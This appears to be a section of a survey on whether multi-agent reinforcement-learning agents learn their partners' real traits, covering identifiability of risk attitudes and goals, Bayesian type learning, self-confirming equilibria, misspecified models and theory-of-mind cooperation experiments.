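Given a choice between 3.5 for certain and a gamble on 9 or 1, the cautious partner gambles and the pessimist takes the 3.5. One such choice is enough to tell them apart if they are the only candidates and neither makes mistakes, but there are usually more candidates. Suppose that a partner values money by raising it to the power α and gives the good outcome a weight of 4^(−α). Every partner of this form values a gamble on X or nothing at X/4, whatever the value of α. The cautious partner has α = 0.5, the pessimist has α = 1, and partners with values in between are somewhat cautious and somewhat pessimistic. A partner with α = 0.75 values the gamble on 9 or 1 at about 3.36, so it would also take the safe 3.5. To place a partner in this range, the researcher has to vary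 the safe payment and find where the partner switches.

Money already won can have the same effect as a lower prize. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of someone who must choose between a safe 50 euros and a gamble on 150 euros or nothing, either with no money or with 1,000 euros already in hand. They expect most people to be bolder in the second case. Suppose the odds are even and the cautious partner applies the square root to its total. With nothing in hand, it takes the safe 50 because the gamble is worth only 37.5 to it. With 1,000 in hand, it gambles because the gamble is worth as much to it as a certain total of about 1,074, more than the 1,050 it would have if it took the safe option. The pessimist takes the safe 50 both times. When Lazzati and Metelli gave a five-step problem of this general type to 15 members of their laboratory, ten made choices that depended on how much they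 had earned so far. A feature that records how often a partner gambles would make the cautious partner look like two different characters, although its utility function never changed.

If partners err more often when two options are close in value, their error rates might also distinguish the cautious partner from the pessimist, even on gambles whose lower prize is zero. Multiplying all the payments by 100 multiplies the difference in value between two options by 10 for the cautious partner and by 100 for the pessimist, so the pessimist's error rate should fall faster. Cao and colleagues' theorem relies on this kind of information, which is only as reliable as the assumption about how errors arise.

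Prior knowledge of a partner can replace a new gamble. An observer who already knows that a partner values money at face value can conclude from the threshold of X/4 that it expects to win one time in four, as in the tennis case. An observer who instead assumes, as Lazzati and Metelli do, that partners know the odds would conclude from the same threshold that the partner is cautious. Each conclusion depends on its assumption, so the second observer would mistake a real pessimist for a cautious partner.

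### Two goals on one path

The same problem arises when the trait is intent. For example, a partner might start at one end of a long corridor that forks at the other end into two rooms, one with a red landmark and one with a blue landmark. Whichever landmark it wants, it has to walk down the corridor first. Each step is equally likely under both goals, so by Bayes' rule an observer should be as unsure of the goal at the fork as at the start. Watching more episodes doesn't help if they all stop before the fork. If the partner plans well, its first step past the fork is enough to tell the goals apart.

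An ego agent may still appear to know its partner's goal in the corridor. If 80% of its training partners wanted red, it can predict red every time and be right in four cases out of five without having learned anything about its current partner. To test whether it infers intent, the researcher has to make partners with different goals act differently. One way is to move the landmarks so that the shortest routes diverge at the first step. Another is to block the direct way to the red room, so that a partner that wants red has to take a detour while one that wants blue continues as before.

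Goals can also share a path beyond the fork. A partner may enter the red room because it wants the landmark, or because a door behind the landmark leads to something it wants more. Both goals predict the same moves until the partner reaches the landmark, and only what it does next distinguishes them. The researcher therefore has to name the possible goals before deciding whether a game can tell them apart.

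The researcher can make this check by simulation before training any ego agent. Write P(a | h, z) for the probability that a partner with trait z takes action a after the course of play h, and compute for each pair of rival traits

$$D(z,z')=\max_{h,\,a}\big|P(a\mid h,z)-P(a\mid h,z')\big|$$

over every course of play that can occur in the planned games. For the cautious partner and the pessimist, D is 0 as long as every gamble has nothing as its lower prize, and 1 as soon as a gamble on 9 or 1 meets a safe 3.5. For the two goals it is 0 in the corridor and 1 at the fork. If D is 0 for some pair, the researcher must add a game, supply an assumption, or treat the two traits as one.

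A small D is also a warning sign. If one trait leads a partner to gamble half the time and the alternative leads it to gamble 60% of the time, an observer needs about 265 choices to tell them apart with 95% accuracy. An ego agent that sees twenty choices per episode cannot do that reliably, so even the best possible learner would fail a test that required it.

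## Why repeated play rewards prediction rather than truth

An ego agent may never learn a partner's trait, even when the game could reveal it. Long experience improves the agent's predictions, and game theorists have proved that under certain conditions these predictions become almost perfect. But accurate predictions do not guarantee that the agent knows its partner's traits, for three reasons. The agent sees only the situations that arise in play. Training preserves information about a partner only where it affects the agent's reward. And in some games, an agent with a false model earns more than one with a true model.

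### Evidence from the path of play

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who repeat the same game forever. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule, and chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff. The beliefs may be far from the truth, but they must give some probability to everything that can really happen. The paper proves that each player's predictions of future play then become accurate, and that the players eventually behave as in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could gain by changing strategy alone.

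Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, carried the part about prediction over to games whose state changes from step to step, such as grid worlds. Their ego agent has a list of types that its partner might be. A type is a complete program that takes in the history of play and gives each possible action a probability. The agent starts with a prior belief P(θ) in each type θ and updates it by

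$$\Pr(\theta\mid H^t)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\pi(a^{\tau}\mid H^{\tau},\theta)$$

where H^t is the history up to step t, and π(a | H, θ) is the probability that type θ would take the action the partner really took. Their first theorem states that for any small ε there is a time after which

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,P_{\text{belief}}\;\le\;P_{\text{true}}\;\le\;(1+\varepsilon)\,P_{\text{belief}}$$

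for every future course of play that can occur. The partner must keep one type throughout, that type must be on the list, and the agent must give every type on the list some probability at the start. The proof treats the changing surroundings as one more player whose moves are the changes of state, so that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies.

Multiplying the probabilities can fail if the partner's type changes between rounds. Suppose the partner is equally likely in each round to be a type that always plays A or one that always plays B. Once both moves have occurred, each type's probability for one of them is zero, so both products are zero and the agent has no usable beliefs left. Adding the probabilities instead solves this case but creates errors in others. If the partner always plays A, and the list contains that type and one that plays A or B with equal probability, the agent's belief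 settles at two thirds for the first type and one third for the second, when it should all go to the first. Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sums are reliable if the types never choose the same action and never act at random, but few realistic partners would meet that condition.

Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only correct predictions. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with a partner that has two possible types. In each round, both players choose C or D, which we can read as "cooperate" and "defect". Both types play C as long as the ego agent played C in the previous round. After the ego agent plays D, a lenient partner switches to D forever with probability 0.1, and a strict partner with probability 0.5.

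While the ego agent cooperates, both types play C with certainty. Every observation multiplies both beliefs by the same number, so an agent that began at 50:50 is still at 50:50 after a million rounds, having predicted every move correctly. Suppose that it then defects once and the partner retaliates at once. Belief in the strict type becomes

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{0.5\times 0.5+0.5\times 0.1}=\frac{5}{6}$$

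From then on both types always play D, so no later move can shift the agent's belief. Its predictions are perfect again, even though it still assigns the lenient type a probability of one in six. If the partner instead forgives three defections and retaliates after the fourth, the agent's belief in the strict type stops at 0.46.

Albrecht and colleagues' agent considers what an action would teach it, so it might deliberately test its partner if the payoffs make a test worthwhile. Their example does not specify the payoffs. Suppose that in each round the ego agent scores 3 if both cooperate, 5 if it alone defects, 1 if both defect and 0 if only the partner defects, and that each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The ego agent's expected totals are then as follows.

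| Partner | Ego agent always cooperates | Ego agent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient (0.1) | 30 | 31.1 |
| Strict (0.5) | 30 | 17.3 |

The two types call for different play, so the trait matters to the agent's reward. But if the agent initially thinks the two types are equally likely, a first defection is worth at most about 27, even if somebody told it the partner's type immediately afterwards. That is less than it would get by always cooperating, so the best possible agent cooperates forever and never learns the partner's type.

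*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) describes the general situation. In such an equilibrium, each player responds as well as possible to its beliefs. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play but may be wrong about what would happen if a player acted differently, and no player ever observes anything that contradicts them. In the game above, the ego agent might be certain that its partner retaliates after any defection, when in fact the partner always cooperates. The agent cooperates and earns 30, though it could earn 50 by defecting in every round. Because it never defects, it never finds out that its belief is false. Two players who really did retaliate could be in a Nash equilibrium with the same moves, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does not exclude this outcome.

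Their condition on beliefs is also harder to meet than it looks when the partners are learning too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a circular problem in which an agent enlarges its set of hypotheses to include another learner, which may change the agent's own best policy, so the other learner's hypotheses may have to grow in turn. *Impossibility of predicting* (2012) describes very simple games in which players almost never learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever their prior beliefs and methods of learning. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) offers a theoretical solution, with classes of policies large enough to contain the best responses to beliefs about those same classes. The problem does not arise with frozen partners, because their policies do not depend on what the ego agent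 believes.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) extends the convergence result to language models. The proof assumes that the models act as if they draw one hypothesis about the opponent at random, in proportion to their belief in it, and respond to that hypothesis. It excludes a class of games in which learning and good responses cannot coexist. In Kang's account, Nachbar showed in 1997 that requiring beliefs to include the truth can contradict requiring perfect responses in every conceivable situation. Norman avoided this contradiction in 2022 by requiring accurate predictions and good responses only in the situations that play reaches. This made the theory consistent, but it no longer covers situations that never arise, which are where two traits with the same record would lead to different behavior.

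Kang also examined agents that predict only the opponent's next move and respond to it. Kang proved that these agents reach an equilibrium of the single round, but they should generally fail to sustain patterns that depend on later rewards and punishments. Simulations with a small language model, Qwen 3.5-27B, supported this. How much an agent has to model about its partner depends on what the game rewards.

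### What the task does not require

In another of Albrecht and colleagues' examples, the partner alternates between two moves, L and R, starting with L. The ego agent's list contains a type that always plays R and a type that repeats L, R, R. Each predicts the partner correctly about half the time. The agent completes the task once it chooses the same move as the partner. On the second move both false types predict R and the partner plays R, so the agent finishes by the second move however it weighs the two types.

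If the list instead contains a single type that plays R, L, R, L, that type captures the partner's habit of alternating, which the other two types miss, but it is one step out of phase with the partner. The agent chooses R whenever the partner chooses L, and L whenever the partner chooses R, so it never completes the task, and it has no other type to switch to. Albrecht and colleagues call a list critical if it can trap the agent in a loop like this, where it keeps choosing actions that it expects to work while a different action would work. Their remedy is to add a method that learns the partner's behaviour from scratch during play.

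They also worked out when a false list is as good as the truth. Take two versions of a game in which the agent earns 1 for completing the task and nothing otherwise. In version X the agent always knows its partner's type, and in version Y it has only its list and its beliefs. The list is optimal if Y is at least as likely as X to finish by any given deadline. Albrecht and colleagues prove that this holds if there is a probabilistic bisimulation between X and Y, which means that one can sort the states of the game into groups such that:

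1. The starting state of X is in the same group as that of Y.
2. Finished states share a group only with other finished states.
3. From any two states s and s′ in the same group, X and Y move into each group G with the same probability.

In symbols, the third requirement is

$$\mu_X(s,G)=\mu_Y(s',G)$$

The condition covers only how the game moves, so the agent's beliefs about its partner can be wrong as long as they lead to the same movement. Suppose the agent in the matching task wants to finish early and thinks "L, R, R" more likely than "always R". It plays L on the first move, matches the partner and finishes, just as an agent that knew the truth would. The game ends before the third move, where the false type would first differ from the real partner.

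An agent can check its list of hypothesised types during play. Albrecht and colleagues describe a statistical test that compares a hypothesised type with the partner's observed actions. In a long game, the test could reject "L, R, R". It could not distinguish the lenient partner from the strict one while the ego agent cooperates, because both then act identically.

### An embedding trained on the ego agent's own returns

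A neural network trained on reward has no list of types, but the same economy affects what it keeps. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* builds this into the design of an agent called MIX. Its embedding of future rewards is one of four, and the agent learns how much to rely on each:

1. Four recurrent encoders each take in the ego agent's current observation and previous action, and output an embedding.
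2. Training makes these embeddings predictive of four things: the opponent's next action, the opponent's current observation, the state of the game shortly afterwards, and the ego agent's own rewards over the next few steps.
3. A gating network weights the four embeddings, feature by feature, and adds them together.
4. The policy takes in the result along with the current observation. Reward trains the policy and the gate, but not the encoders.

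The first three encoders learn by reducing the squared error of their predictions. The encoder for future rewards solves a matching problem instead. Write R_t for the sum of the ego agent's rewards over the next H steps, and s(z, R) for a learned score of how well an embedding z goes with a sum R. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\exp\big(s(z_t,R_t)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(s(z_t,R_j)/\tau\big)}\right]$$

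where j runs over all the moments in a training batch and τ sets how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The encoder has to produce an embedding from which one can pick out the rewards that really followed. With 100 candidates and no information, the loss is log 100, or about 4.6, and it falls as the embedding and the rewards come to share more information.

The researchers justify this objective with an inequality. If G_t is the ego agent's whole discounted return from step t onwards, o_t its observation, and r the sequence of its next H rewards, then

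$$H(G_t\mid o_t,z_t)\;\le\;H(r)-I(z_t;r)+C$$

where H(·) is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and I is mutual information. The proof splits the return into the next H rewards and everything after them. C is the uncertainty about everything after, which the embedding does not affect in this bound. The discounted sum of the next H rewards cannot be more uncertain than the rewards themselves, and knowing z_t removes I(z_t; r) of that uncertainty. The result requires rewards that take separate values, such as +1 and −1, which was the case in all the games tested.

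More shared information therefore lowers an upper bound on the agent's uncertainty about its own return, but not necessarily the uncertainty itself. C may also be large, since H was only two steps in two of the four games. The inequality has no term for the opponent, so an embedding that recorded only how close the ego agent was to some food would also lower the bound.

MIX nevertheless played well. The researchers compared it with LIAM, MeLIBA, an agent without opponent modelling, and OMG, which represents intent as a future state of the game.

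| Game | Ego agent's task | Single embeddings that worked well | MIX against the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | Win 33 to 50 hands of three-card poker | Opponent's observations, future states | Among the best, with LIAM |
| Predator-prey | Touch exactly one of three predators at a time | Future rewards | Broadly ahead |
| Foraging | Collect food, some of which takes two agents | Future rewards | Ahead or level, and slightly behind OMG in one setting |
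| Football | Score past six built-in opponents | Opponent's actions | Ahead |

Each individual embedding did badly in at least one game. Predicting future rewards worked best in two games but poorly in poker, where the agent needs to infer the hidden card. MIX had its clearest advantage when the opponents were most diverse, and it still did better than the other methods when they were enlarged. In predator-prey and foraging, all methods generally did worse against unfamiliar opponents than familiar ones.

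The researchers trained a linear classifier on 1,600 episodes to identify the opponent from embeddings of future rewards, and tested it on another 400. In poker, predator-prey and foraging, it did well above chance and better than with an untrained encoder. The same was true of the combined embedding. This is good evidence that an objective about an agent's own rewards can teach a network to distinguish the agent's opponents. But the classifier chose among opponents that the agent had met in training, so the result concerns identity rather than traits.

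In the poker game, the ego agent may need to know little about its opponent to play well. Two probabilities define each opponent: how often it bluffs by betting with a Jack after the ego agent passes, and how often it calls a bet with a Queen. Apart from one optimal point, the possible opponents fall into six regions, and within each region the same counter-strategy wins. The researchers chose six opponents for training and drew six new ones for testing, one from each region. If the training opponents also cover the six regions, an ego agent could do well against every new opponent by recognising its region and choosing the matching counter-strategy. The opponent's bluffing rate matters only if it changes the region, so an embedding could merge two opponents in one region that bluff at different rates, and the same counter-strategy would still beat both.

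### False models that earn more

In the cases so far, missing knowledge has reduced the ego agent's payoff little or not at all, but a false belief can even increase it. Albrecht and colleagues found a mild case in simulated repeated games. Their ego agent earned consistently more when it initially gave extra probability to the partner types it would profit most from facing, although its initial beliefs had no influence on the partner's real type. They suggest that optimism shapes the agent's first moves. If the partner is of a profitable type, play goes as planned; otherwise, the agent soon corrects its belief.

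*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) studies false beliefs that persist. In the paper, a model is the set of beliefs an agent considers possible, and it is misspecified if the truth is not in that set. Agents with different models meet in pairs, adopt the belief in their set that best fits their experience, and choose the best response to it. Models whose holders earn more become more common over time.

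One of their examples is a market with two firms. Suppose that each firm's profit per unit is 12 minus the total output of both, plus random noise. If both firms understand the market, each produces 4 units and earns 16 on average. If one firm wrongly believes that each unit lowers the price by only half as much as it really does, it produces 6, its better-informed rival cuts back to 3, and the mistaken firm earns 18 while the rival earns 9. The mistaken firm never discovers its error, because it fits its belief to what it sees by concluding that the profit per unit starts from 7.5 rather than 12. At a total output of 9, it therefore expects a profit per unit of 7.5 − 4.5 = 3, which matches the true average of 12 − 9 = 3.

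No false model can earn more than 18 in this market against well-informed rivals, but another one, which He and Libgober call an illusion of control, also earns 18. The firm believes that its profit per unit is 6 − a/2, where a is its own output, and that its rival's output makes no difference. The formula gives the correct profit because it already includes how much a sensible rival would cut its output.

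In a general theorem, He and Libgober prove that some misspecified model can invade a population of well-informed agents whenever, in at least one of the possible games, an agent could commit to a strategy in advance and earn more than in the best equilibrium where both players behave alike. The theorem assumes that the numbers of games and strategies are finite and that agents can tell the games apart from experience. In a numerical example with two equally likely games, the well-informed agents earn 0.3 in one and 0.4 in the other, for an average of 0.35. Invaders with an illusion of control adapted to each game earn 0.3 and 0.5, for an average of 0.40. No invader with a single fixed belief can beat 0.35, so the false model has to include some learning in this example.

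A false model's advantage depends on opponents recognising which kind of agent they face and giving way to the stubborn one. He and Libgober show that no false model earns more than the correct one when agents never know which group an opponent belongs to and there is only one game, whose strategies everyone can observe. A false model also cannot earn more when other players' actions do not affect the payoff. Training with frozen partners is close to this second case. The partners react to the ego agent's moves, but they are a fixed part of its environment, and an agent with a correct model of them can choose any profitable commitment itself. The risk that a false model will earn more is greater when partners keep learning and adapt to the ego agent.

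### Coarse models of an opponent

He and Libgober also use the centipede game to examine a false model of the opponent, rather than of the market as with the firms. Two players alternate between passing and stopping, for at most K turns, and the game ends when one stops. Every pass adds g to the players' combined payoff. But if the opponent stops on the next turn, the player who passed ends up with ℓ less than if it had stopped. Two fully rational players stop on the first turn and earn nothing, because each expects the other to stop just before it would.

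Some players reason more coarsely. They put all the opponent's turns into one "analogy class" and assume that the opponent stops with the same probability on each. For example, let K = 10, g = 2 and ℓ = 4, and suppose a coarse player meets a rational player who has the second role. The coarse player sees its opponent pass on turns 2, 4, 6 and 8 and stop on turn 10, so it concludes that the opponent stops with probability 20% on each of its turns. This belief matches the average but is wrong on every turn, and it makes passing look attractive almost to the end. The average payoffs over both roles are as follows.

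| Player | Against a rational opponent | Against a coarse opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0 | 11 |
| Coarse | 6 | 9 |

Rational players exploit coarse ones, but they get nothing from each other. When coarse players are rare they earn more than rational players, and when everyone is coarse a rational newcomer earns more. The two kinds earn the same when coarse players make up

$$1-\frac{\ell}{g\,(K-2)}=1-\frac{4}{16}=75\%$$

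of the population, and both then average 8.25. He and Libgober prove that this mixture is stable if K ≥ 4 and g > 2ℓ/(K − 2), and under those conditions the coarse players are always in the majority. Their share grows with longer games and larger gains from passing.

The result applies to the equilibrium in which players pass as often as possible. In some other equilibria, coarse players always stop at once, learn nothing about their opponents and earn the same as rational players. The result also depends on payoffs that reward cooperation. In a more competitive version called the dollar game, a player gets nothing whenever its opponent stops, and rational players earn more than coarse ones, whatever the mix of the two.

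In the centipede game, the coarse player models its opponent as one who "stops 20% of the time". That figure is an average over turns and omits the foresight that explains when the opponent stops, but selection by payoff can still preserve this coarse model. The theorem doesn't transfer directly to reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights of one network rather than the make-up of a population. However, agents that train together and adapt to one another meet some of the theorem's conditions.

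### Better fit and lower pay

A model that fits the data better does not always lead to better decisions, even for an agent on its own. *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2020) shows this with the example of a worker who chooses an effort of 3, 4 or 5. Income equals effort plus noise, and more effort has a higher cost. The tax rate is one sixth on income up to about 5.3 and eleven twelfths on income above that.

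- Workers who assume a single flat rate estimate it at about 21% and choose an effort of 5, which leaves them about 2.60 on average.
- Workers who allow for a smoothly rising rate fit the same data better. But the data come from incomes around 5, where the rate jumps, so they overestimate how steeply it rises everywhere and choose an effort of 3, which leaves them about 2.50.
- The best choice is 4, which would leave them about 2.80.

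The improved model yields lower payoffs, so it dies out and the cruder one persists. Fudenberg and Lanzani assume that each generation learns from the actions of the previous one and inherits a model but no estimates. The better model does badly because it is still wrong and the agents using it have data on only one kind of behaviour. More varied data make this less likely, and Fudenberg and Lanzani point out that a group whose members have different preferences, and so act differently, is less likely to keep a false model than a group with uniform preferences.

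An agent designer may therefore improve an encoder's predictions of a partner and see the ego agent's reward fall, even when the training code is correct. Selecting models by fit instead of payoff would not be enough to rule out false models. Ba's *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* considers agents who switch to a rival model when it explains their observations sufficiently better. Even with unlimited data, a false model can survive against the correct one if it predicts the outcomes of equilibrium play well and the agent's initial beliefs are concentrated near that equilibrium. A simple false model can even be more robust than a complex true one when the agent's beliefs are entrenched.

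Self-confirming equilibria are the hardest to dislodge. Fudenberg and Lanzani prove that they resist the introduction of any broader model, even one that contains the truth, because the existing beliefs already fit everything that happens. The agent that cooperates out of fear of a harmless partner is in such an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Lanzani note that forced experiments would change this by showing agents the results of actions they normally avoid. New situations can also reveal those results, and can make it worthwhile to learn what a partner really wants.

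## When learning a partner's real traits pays

An agent that keeps meeting the same few situations can do well by remembering what worked in each. A partner's preferences become worth knowing when the situations keep changing, because the preferences carry over to situations the agent has never seen. *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2014) works out how fast the situations have to change for this knowledge to be useful. Its learners are evolving populations rather than neural networks, but the argument relies mostly on counting, and a similar count helps to judge a training setup before anyone examines the network's internals.

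### New outcomes in a fixed game

The smallest version of their game has two moves. The first mover goes left or right, then the second mover goes left or right, and play stops at one of four end points. This tree never changes, but what the players find at its end points does:

1. There is a stock of outcomes, each worth some amount to the first mover and some amount to the second.
2. In each round, chance draws an outcome from the stock for each end point. Large populations of first and second movers pair off at random and play the resulting game.
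3. Players see what each end point is worth to themselves, but not what it is worth to the other side. Afterwards they see what everybody chose.
4. Strategies that earned more in the round become more common.
5. After a certain number of rounds, a new outcome joins the stock for good.

The second mover picks whichever of the two remaining outcomes it prefers, so only the first mover has anything to predict. Naive first movers learn each game separately. They can use any strategy, however sophisticated, in a game they have seen before, but in a new game they consider only their own payoffs, for example by choosing the side with the higher average. Sophisticated first movers record which outcome second movers chose from each pair, and use that record whenever a second mover would face the same pair again.

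A rule based only on the first mover's own payoffs can't replace that record. Suppose going left gives the first mover 4 or 1, going right gives 3 or 2, and the second mover chooses which. Going left is correct only if the second mover prefers the outcome worth 4 to the one worth 1. If the two players' payoffs are unrelated, this happens half the time, so any fixed rule will be wrong in half of such games.

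With N outcomes there are N⁴ possible games but only N(N − 1)/2 pairs of outcomes for the second mover to rank. Ten outcomes give 10,000 games and 45 pairs, and twenty give 160,000 games and 190 pairs. The key quantity is the number of rounds the players get before the next outcome arrives. Robalino and Robson set it at N^α, rounded down, so a low α means that new outcomes arrive quickly. The table shows the case α = 2.

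| Outcomes | Possible games | Pairs to rank | Rounds before the next outcome | Games seen by then, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 45 | 100 | 3.9% |
| 20 | 160,000 | 190 | 400 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 100,000,000 | 4,950 | 10,000 | 0.34% |

The hundredth outcome adds 99 new pairs, which a player can observe over the next 10,000 rounds. It also adds almost four million new games, so a naive player falls further behind with each new outcome.

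Theorem 1 makes this exact for trees of any length with A actions at each decision. If

$$1<\alpha<A^2-1$$

then the sophisticated players who respond optimally to the preferences they have learned take over the population in every role that has someone to predict. With two actions, α has to lie between 1 and 3. Below 1, each new outcome eventually brings more new pairs than there are rounds to observe them, so even sophisticated players cannot keep up, and the winner depends on how each kind of player behaves when ignorant. Above 3, first movers have eventually seen almost every game before, and a naive player that learns quickly may do just as well. In longer games the upper limit is higher for players who move earlier, because they face many more possible games, while the lower limit stays at 1.

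Sophisticated players also keep their advantage if sophistication lowers their payoff by a small enough fixed amount in each game. Where the theorem applies, nearly every game is new to naive players in the long run, and any naive rule gets some constant share of new games wrong. Naive players' average loss therefore never shrinks to zero, and sophisticated players stay ahead if the fixed amount is smaller than that loss. An earlier model by Stahl had suggested that players who were merely lucky in their choice of strategy could survive alongside smarter ones. In this model their luck does not last, because the right choice depends on random outcomes that have not yet been drawn.

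For an ego agent, the theorem supports learning something less than a partner's full traits. The sophisticated players only record a list of pairwise choices, and Robalino and Robson point out that it makes no difference whether the players think anything at all. The list works for new combinations of familiar outcomes, but it contains nothing about a newly introduced outcome. Knowing that a partner likes red things, by contrast, would help with a new outcome at once. All second movers also share one set of preferences, so the population can take thousands of rounds to learn them. An ego agent that meets a new partner in every episode has to start again each time. With only twenty rounds to observe 45 pairs, it would need a more compact summary of what the partner wants.

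### How well people learn preferences

An agent can learn a partner's preferences from fewer examples if it assumes they are consistent, so that a partner who chooses z over y and y over x will also choose z over x. Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2017), in *Applying "Theory of Mind"*, proved this for a two-move game with N outcomes. The number of examples needed to learn to choose well with a given reliability grows as N⁴ for a naive player, as N² for one who records the partner's choices between pairs of outcomes, and as N for one who also assumes consistency. Doubling the number of outcomes therefore multiplies the three requirements by 16, 4 and 2.

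They then tested whether people learn this way. In 20 sessions, 174 students played for 90 rounds, half of them as first movers, and were randomly paired again each round. Seven outcomes gave 105 strategically different games but only 21 pairs of outcomes. First movers saw a question mark in place of the other player's payoff. After round 15, the researchers removed games in which one side was better whatever the second mover did. After round 30, they also removed games in which choosing the side with the higher average gave the right answer, so first movers could rely on little except past choices.

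First movers learned something they could carry from game to game. In an unfamiliar game, they were about 9 percentage points more likely to choose correctly if their own partners' past choices had revealed the relevant preferences. Memory of whole games cannot explain this gain. Having played the same game before added about 5 points. When first movers had to work out the answer by combining past choices and assuming consistent preferences, the gain was about 4.5 points, but the standard error was 3.4, so it could easily be chance. These effects are modest, since someone who used the revealed preferences perfectly would have chosen correctly nearly every time. First movers also made little use of what other pairs did, although the screen showed it after every round.

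Kimbrough and colleagues compared the results with scores on a questionnaire about autistic traits. People near the low end of the scale gained 13 points from evidence that required combining choices, while people near the high end lost 6. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the skill is part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute wants and beliefs to others. However, people with low scores also gained more from having played the same game before (12 points, versus 1 for people with high scores), which doesn't require understanding what anyone wants. The questionnaire scores may therefore partly reflect how closely people followed the experiment.

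### Partners that differ

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, varied the partners as well as the games. Their agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, cares about other players to the extent that it believes they care about others in the same way. The value it puts on a result is

$$U_i=R_i+\sum_{j\neq i}B_{ij}\,R_j$$

where R_i is its own payoff, R_j the payoff of player j, and B_ij the probability it gives to player j having this same utility function. Suppose it can pay 1 to give a partner 3. Giving is worth −1 + 3B, so it gives whenever B is above one third. It starts with B = 0.5, and therefore begins by being generous.

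From then on, it updates B by Bayes' rule. If Alice keeps her money in the first round, Bob concludes that she is probably selfish. If she keeps it after Bob has kept his, she may be selfish, or she may be a Reciprocator who has concluded that Bob is selfish. A simple count of how often Alice gives would treat the two cases alike.

Each game in their main simulations is new, with two or three players and a random number of options that have random costs and benefits. No option has a label such as "cooperate". The Reciprocator competed in a population of ten with selfish players, who value only their own payoff, and altruists, who value everyone's payoff equally. Selfish players dominated when each pair played one or two games, but the Reciprocator was the most common type when each pair played three or more. With nine games per pair, it beat the selfish type as long as players took an unintended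 action less than 30% of the time. With more errors, the Reciprocator needed longer interactions because each choice revealed less about the player. As in Robalino and Robson's model, learning about others is worthwhile only if there is time to do it.

The Reciprocator took longer to distinguish an altruist from another Reciprocator than to recognise a selfish player, because both are generous to a generous partner. It learned faster when it could watch other pairs play, since only altruists keep giving to selfish players. An ego agent with similar partners could learn as much about them from a few episodes of watching them deal with others as from many episodes of playing with them.

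It is harder to say how much of the success came from inferring values rather than habits. Simple rules such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, require a definition of which action counts as cooperating, so they could not be used in the changing games. The Reciprocator competed with them only in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where it did better in most of the conditions tested. The changing games included no rival that tried to carry a partner's habits from one game to the next. The Reciprocator also received the list of possible types in advance, so it only had to choose among traits rather than discover them.

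Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, left more to learning but studied only one game, a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Their agents were recurrent networks that played half their episodes with another learning agent and half with a random scripted opponent. Each scripted opponent had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agents weren't told which opponent they faced, but they learned to adapt to it within the episode. They also learned to cooperate with each other.

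The researchers attribute the cooperation to the agents' ability to adapt. An opponent can extort an adaptive agent by making cooperation worthwhile for it while keeping the larger share of the reward. When the researchers froze an adaptive agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it. Two agents that had learned extortion then pushed each other towards cooperation, although with one of the two training methods some pairs later went back to defecting.

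Weis and colleagues gave some agents each scripted opponent's five probabilities at the start of the episode, or a marker if the opponent was another learner. Although these agents had better information than those that had to infer what their opponents were like, they ended in mutual defection. So did agents that trained only with another learner. An agent seems to learn to work out what its opponent is like only if its opponents vary and it isn't told who they are. Adding a partner label to speed up training may therefore remove the agent's reason to learn from its partner's behaviour.

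These agents did not necessarily learn a trait. The scripted opponents, like the coin collectors in Treasure Hunt, have no preferences, and an agent can respond perfectly by estimating how its opponent reacts to each result. The cooperation between learners is also weak evidence of how accurate their models are, because it arose from the pressure they put on each other.

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reverses this arrangement by training one pair of agents in many environments. It reports that the agents coordinated with unfamiliar partners, including people, and in environments they had never seen. This challenged the view that agents need varied partners in training to cooperate with strangers. The agents may have learned ways of cooperating that suit most partners, such as keeping out of the way and doing whichever job is free. With only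 one partner at a time to learn from, they had little reason to distinguish between partners, so their success with strangers is not evidence that they model their partners.

An agent can't rely on remembered identities when its partners are new, or on habits tied to one game when the game is new. If only the partners or only the game changes, the agent can still use one of these shortcuts, as the last column of the table shows.

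| Setup | Partners | Games | Knowledge that is enough to do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robalino and Robson | One set of preferences per role | Change | A list of pairwise choices |
| Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues | Three types | Change | Which of the listed types the partner is |
| Weis and colleagues | Random scripts and other learners | Stay the same | How the opponent reacts in this game |
| *Cross-environment Cooperation* | One, which learns too | Change | Conventions that suit most partners |

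Even when both change, learning a partner's trait is useful only if the trait affects what the ego agent should do. In the simulated kitchen, Mon-Williams and colleagues found stronger partner modelling when the ego agent could influence which job its partner did. But if partners keep adapting to the ego agent, it may get more reward with a false model of them than with a true one.

### World-model theorems and partners

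A broader argument would make these details less important. If any agent that copes with enough different situations must contain a correct model of its world, and its partners are part of that world, then such an agent must also model its partners.

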